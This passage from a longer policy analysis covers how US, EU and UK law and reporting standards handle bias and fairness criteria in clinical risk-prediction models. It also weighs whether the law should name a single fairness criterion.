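Hospitals have had one reliable source for the information that section 92.210 requires them to look for. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give users a model card with 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including whether it uses race, sex or age as an input, how valid its predictions are and how fair they are in test data. The rule does not define fairness, so it would have allowed the developer of the invented clinic's original flags to report equal error rates and the developer of its three-score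 model to report calibration.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the HHS office that runs the certification programme, is now withdrawing the requirement through a deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), published on October 28. Most of the rule takes effect on December 28, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors.

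Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the argument over the change. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the non-discrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee software, which seems the stronger argument. Those staff still have to find out which tools use race, sex or age, and from December 28 they will have to get that information from vendors on their own.

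The FDA will fill only part of the gap. Its draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers of AI-enabled devices test and report performance in patient subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age and ethnicity. The guidance sets no maximum difference between groups and, like other FDA guidance, is not binding. Nonalgorithmic adds that many tools built into health records fall outside the FDA's review, so for those the non-discrimination rule will be the only federal protection.

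### Bias and accuracy in European and British device law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more technically detailed. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so a commercial model for predicting hypertension would normally count as high-risk.

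Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", and developers must state in the instructions which measures of accuracy they used. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for specific groups.

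None of this determines which fairness criterion a model should meet. Representative data would reproduce any real difference in base rates between groups, so the conflict between calibration and equalised odds would remain. A developer could also report only the AUC for each group, leaving out both calibration and error rates, unless the assessor asked for more.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set them to start on August 2, 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028. A month later the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties would apply only through device law. For now, manufacturers must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended in its target population but sets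 no fairness criterion. The AI Act as passed lets one assessment cover both sets of rules.

European data protection law restricts the use of ethnicity and health data, but developers need to know patients' ethnicity to compare ethnic groups. Article 10 of the Act therefore allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

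In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates risk models that count as medical devices. In 2021 it published ten principles for machine learning jointly with the FDA and the Canadian regulator. Two of these are that study participants and datasets should represent the intended patients, and that testing should cover important subgroups. The principles do not include a fairness criterion.

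Public bodies in Britain, including National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, also have a duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty in its use of facial recognition, because it never took reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not have to decide what level of bias would be acceptable. An NHS hospital that buys a risk model without checking its results by group would seem to be in a similar position to the police.

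### Separate thresholds and race as an input

Discrimination law distinguishes between treating people worse because of their group and applying the same rule to everyone when it puts one group at a disadvantage. The US terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the British terms are direct and indirect discrimination. A clinic that uses a single threshold on a calibrated score may produce unequal error rates, which patients could challenge as indirect discrimination. If it equalises the rates by using a different threshold for each group, other patients could claim direct discrimination.

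The clinic with 600 blood pressure monitors gives a concrete example of the second claim. To equalise sensitivity, it would refuse monitors to 62 people in group A with a 50% risk of hidden hypertension and give those monitors to 62 people in group B with a 20% risk. If A and B were ethnic groups, each person it refused could say that they would have had a monitor if they had belonged to the other group.

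In the United States this policy has become riskier. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes with federal funding. In July 2026, HHS removed liability for disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, arguing that it encouraged "racial balancing". The department will still consider statistical disparities alongside other evidence when it investigates intentional discrimination. According to LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, the change also deleted a provision that let organisations give special consideration to race to reach groups they served inadequately. A clinic might have used that provision to defend separate thresholds.

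LeadingAge notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear whether unequal error rates between ethnic groups could still breach section 92.210 without evidence of intent. In practice, this probably favours a single threshold, although no regulator has endorsed calibration.

Using race as an input is easier to defend than using a race-specific threshold, because its purpose is to estimate each patient's risk accurately, but it still carries legal risk. The HHS Office for Civil Rights describes race as "more suspect" than age, which is more likely to have a clinical purpose and may not need extensive mitigation. A hospital that keeps race in a model should have evidence that patients would be worse off without it, and should record why it could not measure the underlying cause instead.

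British law makes a similar distinction. The Equality Act allows a clinic to defend indirect discrimination as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, and a threshold based on the harms and benefits of treatment may well meet that test. The Act generally allows no such defence for direct discrimination by race or sex, though it does for age. Separate thresholds for ethnic groups would therefore probably have to qualify as positive action, which the Act permits if it is a proportionate way to overcome a disadvantage or meet a group's different needs. British clinicians already routinely use QRISK3, which includes ethnicity as an input and has separate equations for men and women. A clinic could argue that patients with different risks are not in comparable situations, so giving them different scores is not less favourable treatment.

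The EU's directive on equal access to services likewise states that different care for men and women is not discrimination if it results from physical differences between them. But statistical accuracy is not always a defence. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of actuarial data.

Thresholds set for a clinical reason, such as the lower threshold for kidney disease discussed earlier, carry much less legal risk than thresholds based on ethnicity. Clinical thresholds depend on each patient's own condition, even if more of the patients who benefit belong to one group.

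### What the reporting standards require

Researchers also follow standards that journals and expert groups have written. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for articles about prediction models. Under it, authors should report performance with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups", describe any methods they used to address fairness, and explain why they used them. They should also say whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups, which would help reveal the unequal diagnosis discussed earlier.

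The checklist gives discrimination, calibration and clinical usefulness as examples of what to measure. Reporting both calibration and error rates creates no contradiction, because an article can report fully on a model that fails every fairness criterion. Readers can see the conflict between the criteria only if the article reports both.

The 2025 PROBAST+AI tool helps reviewers judge whether a study's results are trustworthy and relevant to their own patients. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A reviewer could use it to question the Nanjing study's small number of cases or unclear follow-up. It does not set a maximum gap in sensitivity between groups, so a well-conducted study can score well even if it finds a large gap.

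The 29 STANDING Together recommendations, from an international consensus project, cover how to document and use health datasets. Developers should identify "contextualised groups of interest", those that could be at risk of harm in the particular setting, and evaluate the model in those groups. This is more demanding than using a fixed list of sex, age and ethnicity, because developers have to explain why the groups matter and what the data leave out.

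All three standards are voluntary unless a journal, funder or regulator requires them. The audits described earlier found that developers have rarely reported fairness measures.

### Should the law name a criterion?

The best argument for naming one criterion is that developers could no longer choose the metric that makes their model look best. Northpointe could defend COMPAS with PPV while ProPublica condemned it with false positive rates. Unlike a requirement to make "reasonable efforts", a fixed criterion would also let developers know in advance what they must achieve and let a hospital compare two products directly.

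Employment law shows that this is possible but can go wrong. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, a hiring test deserves scrutiny if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. New York City now requires audits of automated hiring tools to publish such ratios. In the invented clinic, even a perfect model would fail the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of its flagging rates would be 0.71.

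A law requiring equalised odds could lead developers to accept distorted scores like those of the penalised statin model, or to assign some care by lottery. Requiring calibration alone would let a developer neglect a group by collecting no useful information about it. A single legal tolerance would also be hard to enforce with datasets as small as the Nanjing model's.

A documented choice suits medicine better, provided the law specifies what developers must disclose. Developers should state the model's purpose, threshold, label, chosen criterion and tolerance before they see the test results. They should then report calibration and all four counts from the confusion matrix for each group, whichever criterion they chose. Anyone who disagreed with the choice could use these figures to calculate the alternatives.

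Records can show problems that nobody would otherwise notice, even though paperwork can become an empty exercise and ONC was probably right that few doctors read the model cards. Nonalgorithmic cites a Medicare pilot in which AI helps to decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after human review. These figures became public only because of a lawsuit over access to records.

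After December 28, American hospitals will have to write such requirements into their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and repeat them whenever a vendor updates a model. Large hospitals may have the staff and bargaining power to do this, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever the vendor chooses to disclose.
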